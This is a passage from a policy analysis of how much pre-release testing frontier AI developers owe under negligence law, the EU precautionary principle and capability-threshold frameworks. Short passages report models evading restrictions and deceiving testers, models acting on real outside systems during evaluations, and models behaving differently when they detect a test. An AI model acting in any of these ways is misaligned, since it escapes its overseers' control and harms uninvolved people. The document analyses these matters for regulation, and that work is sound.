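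Five months earlier, the same court had decided that severity counts as well as probability. This matters for a developer whose model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, because the low probability alone would favour the developer. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), a council mechanic who was already blind in one eye lost the other when a piece of metal flew off a bolt he was hammering. The council had not given him goggles, which hardly anyone in the trade wore. E-Law Resources' *Paris v Stepney* explains that the Lords held the council should have provided them because an accident would be worse for him than for a worker with two good eyes. Even Lord Simonds, who would have decided for the council, rejected the Court of Appeal's view that only the chance of an injury mattered, not its gravity.

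The third case concerned a ship that leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. According to E-Law Resources' *The Wagon Mound No.2*, sparks from welding set fire to debris in the oil, and the blaze destroyed boats and a wharf. In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, decided in 1966, the Privy Council in London held the shipowner liable even though the chance of a fire had been very small. Lord Reid wrote that a reasonable person would neglect a small but real risk only for a "valid reason", such as the considerable expense of removing it. The shipowner had no such reason, because discharging the oil was an offence and a waste of money.

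The oil case is the closest of the three to the cost-benefit reading. Under it, the low probability of a danger is not enough reason for a developer to skip a cheap test, such as a €5,000 check, that could reveal it. Package C is different because €15 million is the kind of expense Lord Reid had in mind.

Lord Reid did not, however, accept cost as an excuse for every risk. In the cricket case he had said that if a club could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all, however difficult the risk was to remedy. On that view, a developer may weigh the cost of a test against a small risk, but must reduce a substantial risk or keep the model off the market. Lord Reid did not have to decide whether a tiny chance of an enormous loss is a small risk or a substantial one, because the losses in these cases were far smaller: one injured pedestrian, one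 blinded mechanic and one burnt wharf.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law deliberately favours precaution. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground road that workers used. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr, explains that an owner could escape liability only by proving it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach.

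In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained what "reasonably practicable" meant. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time and trouble. The owner may omit the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. This test is stricter than the Hand formula, which allows a precaution to be omitted when its burden is even slightly greater than the expected harm it would prevent.

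The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Great Britain, states that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on how far the cost of a precaution must exceed its benefits before it can be left out, and that it has no formula of its own. It reports rules of thumb that go back to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under these, costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones.

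With a factor of 3, the developer in the example must run package B unless it costs more than 3 × €2.4 million = €7.2 million. It costs €3 million, so the developer must run it. Other factors give these results, using the central probability and the €100 billion loss:

| Package | Cost divided by value | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | Required | Required | Required |
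| B | 1.25 | Required | Required | Required |
| C | 9.4 | Not required | Not required | Required |

The gross disproportion test therefore requires package B, even though its costs and benefits are close, and a developer cannot avoid it by slightly lowering its estimate of the risk. Whether package C is required depends on whether officials treat a frontier model as a low or a high risk to the public, which again depends on the disputed probability of harm.

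The weighting factor is also small compared with the disagreement among the experts, whose estimates of expected loss differ by a factor of a million. At a probability of 1 in a million and a loss of €100 billion, package A is worth €16,000. Even a weighting of 10 would raise that to only €160,000, so the developer would not be required to spend €200,000 on it.

HSE partly addresses this by expecting companies to vary their assumptions and show how the result changes, particularly when they use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against further measures. It also does not accept such an analysis as the only argument, or as a reason to fall below established good practice. A developer who presented only the central estimate would not meet the first expectation, because moderate changes to the estimate reverse the answer on both B and C.

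The rule may also be weaker than its name suggests. *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) was a UK Supreme Court case about knitting workers who had lost hearing in noisy factories. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* reports that the ruling requires a disproportion between the risk and the measures, but that it "need not be gross". HSE's guidance still uses the older wording. If any clear disproportion is enough, package C is easy to refuse, and refusing package B, which costs 1.25 times its value, becomes arguable again.

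### The EU's challenge to "reasonably practicable"

The European Commission once tried to have the British rule declared unlawful. A 1989 EU directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", but the British statute required this only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Commission argued that this let employers weigh money against safety, although the directive's preamble warned against subordinating safety to "purely economic considerations".

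The United Kingdom replied that the defence was narrow, because an employer had to prove gross disproportion and the courts ignored the employer's financial position when they assessed the sacrifice. On that approach, package C costs €15 million whether the developer is a start-up or one of the largest companies in the world. Mougan and colleagues would instead measure the burden relative to the provider's size.

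The European Court of Justice dismissed the challenge in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). It found that the directive did not require employers to pay for every accident regardless of fault. The Commission had accepted that employers need not remove all risk, and that some risks are too small to require precautions. But the Commission never clearly explained what the employer's duty then was, so it could not show that the British wording narrowed it.

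The judgment supports British-style weighing less than the result suggests. The Court held that the Commission had to prove an infringement and had not done so. It did not approve gross disproportion as a standard. A developer could cite the case to show that EU safety law does not automatically exclude questions of cost, but not to show that EU law has adopted the British test.

### Reasonable care or "as far as possible"?

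The same dispute arose again when the EU drafted the AI Act. For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, the Commission proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that nobody could comply with this literally, because one more precaution is always possible.

They drew on experience with medical devices, where the Commission had insisted on the same phrase and ruled out economic considerations. Manufacturers still considered costs, and some consultants advised them to put the economic analysis in a separate document. In practice, companies could satisfy the rule by following the "state of the art", a phrase so vague that it might mean little more than current good practice in the industry. The strict wording had hidden the weighing of costs and left it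 to companies and technical standards bodies.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred an openly stated standard of reasonableness. Besides the likelihood and severity of harm and the cost of a precaution, they would count the precaution's effect on the usefulness of the activity. A lower speed limit, for example, prevents accidents but makes driving less useful. They accepted that commercial developers have an interest in resolving every uncertainty in favour of lower costs. In response, they proposed giving risk more weight than cost, involving regulators and the people affected, and considering gross disproportion as a "third way". They thought gross disproportion suited AI because AI has many improbable but grave risks, and because some regulators allow a higher ratio of cost to benefit as the risk rises.

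The final Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible". That rule does not cover the testing of frontier models, for which Article 56 uses the word "proportionate", but the objection to limitless duties applies there too. A developer required to test as far as possible would have no reason to stop after package C, which still misses 30% of dangerous cases.

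California nearly put reasonable care into a statute on frontier models when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" of safety, but lawmakers softened it after industry objections.

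The bill would have required courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar companies' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. It specified no acceptable probability and no method for weighing a probability against the cost of a test. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models without regard to how people used them. As a result, no court had the chance to decide what reasonable care would require of a developer like the one in the example.

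### Liability without fault

If a developer stops after package A and a court accepts the central estimate, the developer was not negligent. If the catastrophe happens anyway, the victims bear the €100 billion loss. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm however careful it had been.

In a 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, the American legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued that courts should treat the development and release of the most capable models as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category American law uses for blasting with explosives. To prove negligence, a victim normally has to point to a precaution that the developer should have taken. But nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe, so a developer might take every recognised precaution and still cause a disaster.

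Strict liability would not necessarily produce more tests. In the example, a strictly liable developer that had completed package A would still refuse package B, because it would be spending €3 million to avoid €2.4 million of expected liability. Strict liability would, however, change the decision to release. The developer would count the €8.4 million expected loss remaining after package A as its own cost, and would hold back a model that would earn it less than that. A developer with private evidence of danger would also have reason to act on it, even if no court was likely to discover that evidence.

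One objection to strict liability is that developers receive only part of the benefit their models bring. If this model would earn its developer €5 million and give users another €20 million of value, strict liability would stop a release whose benefits exceed its expected harm. Another objection is that the Restatement does not count an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is in common use, and enormous numbers of people use AI models. Weil's supporters can answer that the activity he wants to regulate is building frontier models, which only a few companies do.

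Because a developer cannot pay out more than it owns, Weil proposes compulsory insurance and, for accidents that could easily have been far worse, punitive damages on top of compensation. The developer would then pay, while still solvent, for the catastrophic risk it had taken. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so they would have to relax that rule. They would also have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been, and the experts in the example differ on that probability by a factor of 10,000.

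## The precautionary reading in EU case law

The cost-benefit rule requires a probability, and the experts on the invented model cannot agree on one. The precautionary principle developed in disputes over food, fuel and pesticides in which nobody could supply a reliable number and authorities wanted to act before the science was settled. For AI models, it would mean testing until there is adequate confidence in the risk estimate, even if nobody can calculate the expected harm.

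There is good reason to want such a rule. If a regulator had to prove that a test was worthwhile before requiring it, tests would be hardest to require for models that nobody had examined closely. A developer could then benefit from knowing as little as possible about its own model.

The two possible mistakes also have very unequal costs. A developer that runs all three packages on a harmless model loses €18.2 million, including the cost of delay, while one that releases a dangerous model may cause a loss of €100 billion that later testing can't undo.

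Testing is also a mild measure. In the main EU cases, authorities banned or restricted products that companies were already selling, and judges upheld most of those decisions on incomplete evidence. Requiring another test doesn't permanently remove a product from the market, and it helps fill the gap in the evidence. Doubts strong enough to justify a ban should therefore be more than enough to justify requiring a test.

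The word "adequate" causes difficulty because an anxious official could always ask for one more test. EU law limits such demands, and the Commission wrote many of the limits itself.

### The Commission's conditions

The EU treaties do not define the precautionary principle, and in 2000 they mentioned it only in connection with the environment. The European Commission thought it also covered human, animal and plant health (*Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*, 2000). EU judges have since described it as a general principle that protects public health, safety and the environment. That description is wide enough to cover a biological attack or the failure of a city's power supply, though a purely financial collapse would fit less easily.

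Officials can rely on the precautionary principle when someone has identified a possible harm, scientists have evaluated it as completely as they can, and the risk is still uncertain. They should not treat the lack of a proven cause or a calculated probability as a reason to do nothing. The European Commission also wanted them to consider the views of credible scientists in the minority. In the example, the view of the expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 would therefore count even if most colleagues disagreed.

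The Communication also cites a ruling by the World Trade Organization's appeal body on growth hormones, the substances at issue in the Fedesa case. The appeal body rejected the view that a risk assessment must be quantitative and establish a minimum degree of risk. The ruling concerned food safety under trade law, but if the same approach applied to AI, a developer could not defeat a request for tests merely by showing that the probability of an extreme harm was below some fixed figure.

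Once officials decide to act, the Commission expects them to meet five conditions:

- The measure must be proportionate to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen, and it must not aim at zero risk.
- Officials must treat comparable cases alike.
- The measure should resemble what authorities already do in similar fields where the scientific data are complete.
- Officials must compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting.
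- They must review the measure as the science develops.

The comparison of benefits and costs should include an economic analysis where that is "appropriate and possible", but it also covers effects that have no price. Health receives more weight than money. This weighting resembles the British rule of gross disproportion, but the Commission gave no multiplier.

The first condition causes the most trouble for AI. The Commission considers choosing an acceptable level of risk a political decision. Pesticide law, for example, requires that a product have no unacceptable effect on the survival of bee colonies. The AI Act does not state what chance of a catastrophe is acceptable, so an official judging whether package C is proportionate has no chosen level of protection to compare it with.

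### Banning an antibiotic against scientific advice

For decades farmers added small amounts of antibiotics to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. In December 1998 the Council withdrew permission for four of them, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, whose medicines would then stop working.

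The evidence against virginiamycin was incomplete, as Segnana explains in *The Precautionary Principle* (2002). Denmark had already banned it based on a report from its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory acknowledged in the report that Danish doctors did not yet use the related human medicines, so there was no acute threat. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban, and that nobody could make a full risk assessment without measuring how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence of such a transfer, but the committee replied that it added nothing new.

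Pfizer challenged the ban before the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), the lower of the two main EU courts. In June 1999 the court's president refused to suspend the ban during the case. He ruled that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health, according to a press release (Court of First Instance, 1999).

The final judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), upheld the ban. The Council did not have to prove that the danger was real or wait until patients fell ill. It could also depart from the committee's advice, because it was politically responsible for the decision and the committee's role was only advisory. But it needed reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the opinion it rejected. The judges accepted that the Council had such reasons, relying partly on three studies of the link between antibiotics in feed and resistance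 in humans. They also gave weight to the fact that resistance is almost impossible to reverse once it has spread.

The judgment also sets the main limit on the principle, which is that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning scientifically unverified conjecture. According to the court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), a risk also requires some probability that the harm will occur, but the judges did not specify how much.

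Pfizer is the strongest precedent for testing a model whose danger nobody can quantify. The Council banned the product outright, although its own expert committee had said the key measurement was missing. An AI regulator who wanted package C would be asking for much less than a ban, but would still need scientific grounds for disagreeing with any experts who thought the package unnecessary.

### Restricting first and testing later

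The fuel additive MMT, a manganese compound that raises the octane level of petrol, posed a different problem because there was no satisfactory way to test it. A 2009 EU directive limited the manganese from MMT in fuel to 6 milligrams per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. It also required the Commission to develop a test method and report by the end of 2012. Lawmakers could lower the limit to zero in light of later evidence, but could raise it only if a risk assessment justified the change.

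In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), Afton, which made and sold MMT, argued that the limits on the additive amounted to a ban and that nobody had carried out a proper risk assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that no public or independent body had assessed MMT's effects on health. Studies by carmakers and studies by MMT producers had reached very different conclusions. The Court thought this left lawmakers with serious doubts, which they could act on.

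Afton also objected that the exact limits had no scientific basis. The Court replied that nobody could calculate a more precise limit while the nature of the harm remained uncertain. It considered it important that the limits were temporary and that lawmakers could revise them once a test method existed. It also noted that Afton's sales to EU countries in 2008 came to less than 0.5% of the MMT sold worldwide, so the burden on the company was small.

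Frontier models resemble MMT in that much of the evidence about them comes from companies that sell them, and reliable tests for some dangers do not yet exist. Afton shows that officials may restrict such a product before a good test exists, which gives the company a strong reason to help develop one.

The case also helps a regulator who has to defend the details of a test. If a developer asks why an uplift study needs 100 participants instead of 80, the regulator may be able to answer that it cannot be more precise yet. That answer would be less convincing if the regulator had no plan to review the number, or if the extra 20 people delayed a valuable product by months.

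### Two pesticide judgments on the same day

In 2008 and 2009, farmers' misuse of certain insecticides killed honeybee colonies in several EU countries. Two studies published in *Science* in March 2012 then suggested that even ordinary doses of two neonicotinoid insecticides could harm colonies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) at first called for more research, noting that the concentrations in the experiments were higher than bees normally encountered in nectar. Its full assessment in January 2013 found high acute risks from several uses of three neonicotinoids, along with many gaps in the data. The Commission restricted all three that May.

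The manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta sued, and Syngenta also claimed at least €367.9 million in compensation. They wanted time to produce the missing data, but the General Court of the European Union refused in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018) because the work would have taken at least another one or two years. It held that the Commission was entitled to find that the public interest in acting at once outweighed the companies' interest in filling the gaps first. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Bayer's appeal in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021).

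The companies also complained that the Commission had not assessed the impact of its restrictions. The General Court answered that the Communication did not require a formal report or precise figures. If officials knew all the consequences in advance, they would not need the precautionary principle. It was enough that the Commission had informed itself about the likely effects of acting and not acting, and taken them into account.

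The proof was an internal note to the responsible commissioner, written five days after EFSA published its assessment. An annex summarised a study the companies had commissioned on how a ban would affect the economy, jobs and the environment. It also recorded that environmental groups wanted a total ban, and that the Commission lacked a complete overview of the alternative products.

The chemical company BASF had more success on the same day with fipronil, another insecticide that the Commission had restricted in 2013. *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), the General Court of the European Union's press release on both judgments, explains that the Commission had never compared the consequences of restricting fipronil with those of taking no action. This breached the precautionary principle itself, so the court annulled the restrictions on fipronil's use. It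 left a related ban on selling treated seeds in place only because BASF, which did not sell such seeds, had no right to challenge it.

An authority therefore needs some scientific basis for its concern and must consider the consequences of its own action. Both requirements are modest. In Bayer, the annex to a briefing note was important evidence that the Commission had considered those consequences. Judges in these fields generally intervene only for a manifest error. A regulator could probably satisfy the rule with a few pages on what package C would cost, who would suffer from the delay, and what might happen without it. The judges would check that somebody had considered these points, which is a much weaker test than whether the decision was right.

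### Which AI risks are more than hypothetical?

The General Court distinguishes a hazard, which is anything capable of causing harm, from a risk, which is the probability that harm will follow. A model that answers difficult questions about pathogens may be a hazard. To show a risk, a regulator needs evidence about how people could use those answers to carry out an attack.

The Pfizer case suggests how much evidence is enough. The feared harm would occur only if bacteria in animals became resistant, the resistance reached people, and a medicine then failed when a patient needed it. The Council could not prove this whole chain or say how often it would occur, but it had scientific support for the main links.

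The risk of biological weapons probably passes on the same basis. Tests can provide evidence of how much a model would help an attacker, and history provides evidence of motive. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, so at least one group has had the intention without the skill. If tests showed that a model could supply much of that skill, the danger would be hard to dismiss as conjecture.

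The risk of offensive hacking passes the test more easily, because people already use AI models to find flaws in real software. Showing that the risk is catastrophic requires further evidence that one attack could spread through many systems or disable an essential service for a long time.

Loss of control is a harder case. For years the argument that it was a risk was mostly theoretical. Researchers have since seen models evade restrictions and deceive their testers, which supports the claim that a model may do things nobody authorised. There is much less evidence that a model would then avoid correction for long enough to cause a disaster. The evidence is probably enough to justify testing whether a model evades oversight, but it would be a weaker basis for banning a model that had shown no such behaviour.

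Regulators can probably justify precautions against harmful manipulation as an everyday harm, because experiments can measure whether a model changes people's opinions. A regulator who wanted to treat it as a catastrophic risk would also have to explain how small changes of opinion could add up to a catastrophe.

The most doubtful cases involve abilities that no model has yet shown. The Code of Practice addresses them in recital (g) of the preamble to its safety chapter. Its signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess. They also accept that they should consider where current trends in research and adoption are heading when they identify risks. A forecast from measured test scores is more than conjecture, because others can check the data and the method. But rising scores on a biology test do not prove that attacks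 are becoming more likely, so a forecast still needs evidence that connects ability to harm.

A regulator may rely on an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100, even if most experts disagree, as long as that expert can explain how it would happen and point to evidence for the main steps. An estimate based only on a feeling is the kind of conjecture that the judges excluded in Pfizer.

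This could be circular, because a regulator might need test results before it could require the test that produces them. The pesticide rules avoid this by setting two standards of evidence. The Commission may open a review when there are "indications" that a substance no longer meets the criteria, but it must reach a conclusion before it restricts the substance. By analogy, a warning sign should be enough to require a moderately priced test, but a regulator should need stronger evidence to block a release. The invented model's score just below the capability threshold is such a warning sign.

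### Packages B and C under the precautionary reading

After package A, it is unclear whether the model lacks the dangerous ability or the testers failed to draw it out. Package B's better elicitation addresses this doubt, and no cheaper option in the example catches as many dangerous cases. On the precautionary reading, the developer should run package B, even though it costs €0.6 million more than it is worth at the central probability and the smaller loss. The experts disagree so widely that a gap this small is not a good reason to stop after package A.

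Package C costs five times as much. If the doubt remains after package B, precaution supports requiring C too, unless a lighter test would be as informative. If the developer proposed a €6 million study with fewer participants that would catch as many dangerous cases, the regulator would have to accept it, because the European Commission expects officials to consider less restrictive alternatives that give equivalent protection.

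Often nobody will know whether the two studies are equally good. A precautionary official would then ask the developer for some reason to believe that the cheaper study is as good, and would prefer package C if the developer gave none.

It is harder to say when confidence becomes adequate. The next table shows how clean results would change the experts' estimates, assuming they all accept the same figures for how many dangerous cases each package catches.

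| Clean results on | Lowest estimate | Central estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No package | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| A | 1 in 1,250,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 125 |
| A and B | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 200 |
| A, B and C | About 1 in 3,300,000 | About 1 in 33,000 | About 1 in 330 |

Everyone becomes less worried, but the experts disagree almost as much at the end as at the beginning. "Test until the experts agree" would therefore be a bad rule for this model, because clean results on these packages would never bring them to agree.

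Setting a level of protection would work better. If lawmakers decided that the central estimate must be below 1 in 15,000, clean results on packages A and B would be enough. With a limit of 1 in 30,000, the developer would also need clean results on package C. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, clean results on all three would not be enough, and the developer would have to improve its safeguards, find better tests or hold the model back. The precautionary principle allows lawmakers to choose any of these limits but doesn't specify one.

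The cost-benefit reading can sometimes reach the same result. For example, giving a tenth of the weight to the most pessimistic expert was enough to make package C worth buying. The readings differ more clearly when nobody can defend a particular set of weights, because a cost-benefit analyst must still choose some, while a precautionary regulator may order the test without them as long as it has looked at the consequences.

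### Can precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He attacked a strong version under which authorities must act against any possible serious harm, even if the evidence is weak. Since acting usually creates risks of its own, he argued, this version forbids both action and inaction. In one of his examples, strict drug testing protects patients from dangerous medicines, but other patients may die while they wait for a good one. He argued that people think the principle gives clear advice only because they overlook some of the risks.

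The same could happen with AI. Delaying package C might leave hospitals without a useful tool or programmers with more unfixed security flaws. A regulator that had to prevent every possible serious harm would have to both delay the model and allow its immediate release, which is impossible.

Sunstein attacked a stronger version of the precautionary principle than the one in EU law. The Commission rejected zero risk as an aim, and the General Court annulled the fipronil restrictions because officials had ignored the consequences of imposing them. His objection still has some force, because a duty to consider the consequences of both acting and not acting doesn't help officials choose when either could lead to disaster.

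Sunstein later defended a precautionary principle for catastrophic harm in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Under its modest form, governments would give very unlikely catastrophes their full expected value instead of ignoring them. Stronger forms add a margin of safety, much as a household pays more for fire insurance than its expected loss. If nobody can assign probabilities at all, it may make sense to avoid the worst outcome, though Sunstein would still consider what would be given up and what new dangers would arise.

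On this view, an extra €0.6 million for package B looks like a reasonable insurance premium. Package C costs €13.4 million more than it is worth at the central probability and the smaller loss, and whether that is a reasonable premium depends on how much society would pay to avoid such a loss. Sunstein gives no general figure.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to state more exactly when planning for the worst is rational. He used the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following John Rawls, he limited the rule to situations where the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that the outcomes they consider must be realistic, a requirement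 similar to the courts' exclusion of purely hypothetical risks.

The example model meets two of these conditions, because the experts' range is so wide that the central estimate deserves little trust, and a catastrophe would be unacceptable. Whether people care little about the gains depends on the decision. Most people lose little by waiting several weeks for a slightly better writing assistant, but some might lose a great deal by giving up a model that could speed the search for a cancer drug.

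Another problem with using maximin to choose tests is that it compares only worst outcomes, which are the same for every package. Even package C misses some dangerous cases, so the worst outcome after it is the same catastrophe as after no testing. In the example, only withholding the model excludes the catastrophe, and even that has a bad worst case if a less careful competitor takes its place.

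Gardiner's argument therefore supports holding back a model more directly than it supports any particular amount of testing. The case for packages B and C depends on the weaker idea that when the worst outcome is unacceptable and nobody trusts the probabilities, people should be willing to pay more than usual to make it less likely. This idea resembles Sunstein's insurance premium, and it does not specify how much more they should pay.

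### When the test is the danger

The precautionary principle also applies to the tests themselves. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each described evaluations in which models had acted on real computer systems outside the test, including a public software project and government websites. Both reported little or no harm, but people who had not agreed to take part had to deal with what the models did.

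Other tests carry dangers besides the theft of a model without its safeguards. Training a model to show its full ability in biology produces a more dangerous model than the one the team set out to study. A badly designed uplift study could teach its participants something harmful, which is one reason researchers use harmless stand-ins.

A very small danger of this kind can matter when the risk under study is also very small. Package C removes another 16% of the original risk, but suppose it also has a 1 in a million chance of causing the catastrophe, for example because a thief steals an unprotected copy of the model. At the central estimate of the original risk, the package removes 16 in a million and adds 1 in a million, so it is well worth running on safety grounds. At the lowest estimate, it removes only 0.16 in a million and still adds 1 in a million, so it makes a catastrophe more likely.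 The two effects balance when the original risk is about 1 in 160,000.

This calculation does not depend on the size of the loss, because the same catastrophe is on both sides. A regulator therefore cannot skip the calculation on the grounds that the harm would be enormous. It has to assess how dangerous the test is, which is part of the comparison the Commission failed to make for fipronil.

The usual remedy is to make the test safer. After its incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Evaluators can also attack copies of software instead of the real thing, keep unprotected models on isolated machines and delete them afterwards. But an isolated test is less realistic, and a model that detects the artificial setting may behave differently than it would in the world. A regulator that demands a realistic test may therefore have to accept some danger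 from the test itself, and should explain why a safer version would not have been informative enough.

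## The capability-threshold reading in company frameworks and the EU Code

The experts in the invented example disagree about the risk of a catastrophe largely because of things no test can measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed. Whether the model could give attackers the help they need is a narrower question that testers can investigate before any harm occurs. On the capability-threshold reading, the answer determines how much more testing the model needs.

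Developers adopted this approach before any law required it. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with similar documents. Capability thresholds are the first shared element it lists. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

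### Why measure ability first?

The chance that a model leads to a catastrophe has two parts:

**chance of catastrophe = chance that the model has the necessary ability × chance of catastrophe if it does**

Suppose all the experts think there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability. The central estimate of 1 in 10,000 then means that a model with the ability has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to disaster. The most worried expert puts that chance at 1 in 10, and the least worried at 1 in 100,000. The experts disagree only about how likely a model with the ability is to lead to disaster, but they all accept that a model without the ability cannot cause the harm that requires it.

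A test good enough to lower the first part from 10% to 0.1% would therefore make every expert's estimate 100 times smaller. The most worried expert's estimate would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, even if that expert's view of attackers stayed the same. The three packages in the example are much weaker, since clean results on all of them lower the estimates by only 70%. But engineers know how to work on better tests of ability, while there is no known way to measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

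A threshold also lets a developer commit in advance. If it publishes the threshold before it sees the test results, outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did. They would find it much harder to notice a company lowering a probability estimate shortly before a launch.

The argument only works for abilities the model lacks. A model that has a dangerous ability may never cause harm, because nobody misuses it or because safeguards stop those who try. Crossing a threshold therefore calls for more tests and stronger safeguards, but not always a ban. The threshold must also be set at the lowest level of ability that is enough to cause the harm. Google applies this principle in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It traces the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and looks for the "minimal set of capabilities" that a model would need, so a route that nobody foresaw will have no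 threshold.

### Three company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since July, and a page Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists it as current. Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. In September, OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds to classify a new model.

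| Developer | What leads to a new assessment | Abilities with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public; discovery that an internal model poses significantly greater risks; a general risk report every three to six months | Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons; replacing the rare experts needed for new ones; sabotage by a model in a high-stakes role; automating AI research |
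| OpenAI | Any new or changed deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not address | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, for hacking, and for AI self-improvement |
| Google | First outside release of a new frontier model; later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety | "Critical" levels for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for evading oversight |

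The thresholds describe what a person could achieve with the model, or what the model could do alone. In biology, for example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it would give a novice trying to create a known threat meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical level if it would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole engineering process without a person. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

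The amount of testing rises in steps. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or needs a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. If the model stays below the preset scores, the committee may recommend nothing further. This resembles the cheap-first approach of Mougan and colleagues and has the same weakness, because a poor automated test can end the inquiry too early.

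### What happens near a threshold

Models' abilities keep growing between tests, so a developer that waited for proof that its model had crossed a threshold would often find out too late. Google therefore sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response, which usually involves safeguards. If the company decides the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

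Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that accounts for both the amount of computing and the efficiency of the methods. In October 2024 the company replaced that number with a more general duty to show that a model was far enough from the threshold. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its methods could not predict the gap with confidence. By February 2026 the company was reporting that ruling out its threshold for AI research had become increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it liked.

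OpenAI faced the same problem with hacking in August 2026. Its upcoming model Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that was not under stricter security, tested its safeguards harder, and planned further tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

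OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that led the company to place Astra at the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that the model might have seen the material in training (contamination), so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then set it to work on a browser and an operating system with strong defences, and it found ways to take control of both. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections, as its *Safety overview* (2026) explains.

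The episode is good evidence for the capability-threshold reading. A warning from relatively cheap tests led to harder and more realistic ones, and nobody had to estimate the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack to justify them. It is weaker evidence that a threshold will stop a model's development or release. Under the OpenAI framework, development should halt at the Critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused parts of the work, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and released the model 27 days after the first public warning. OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient. Hacking is also one of the easier dangers to test, and nobody can check as directly whether a model's advice would produce a working biological weapon.

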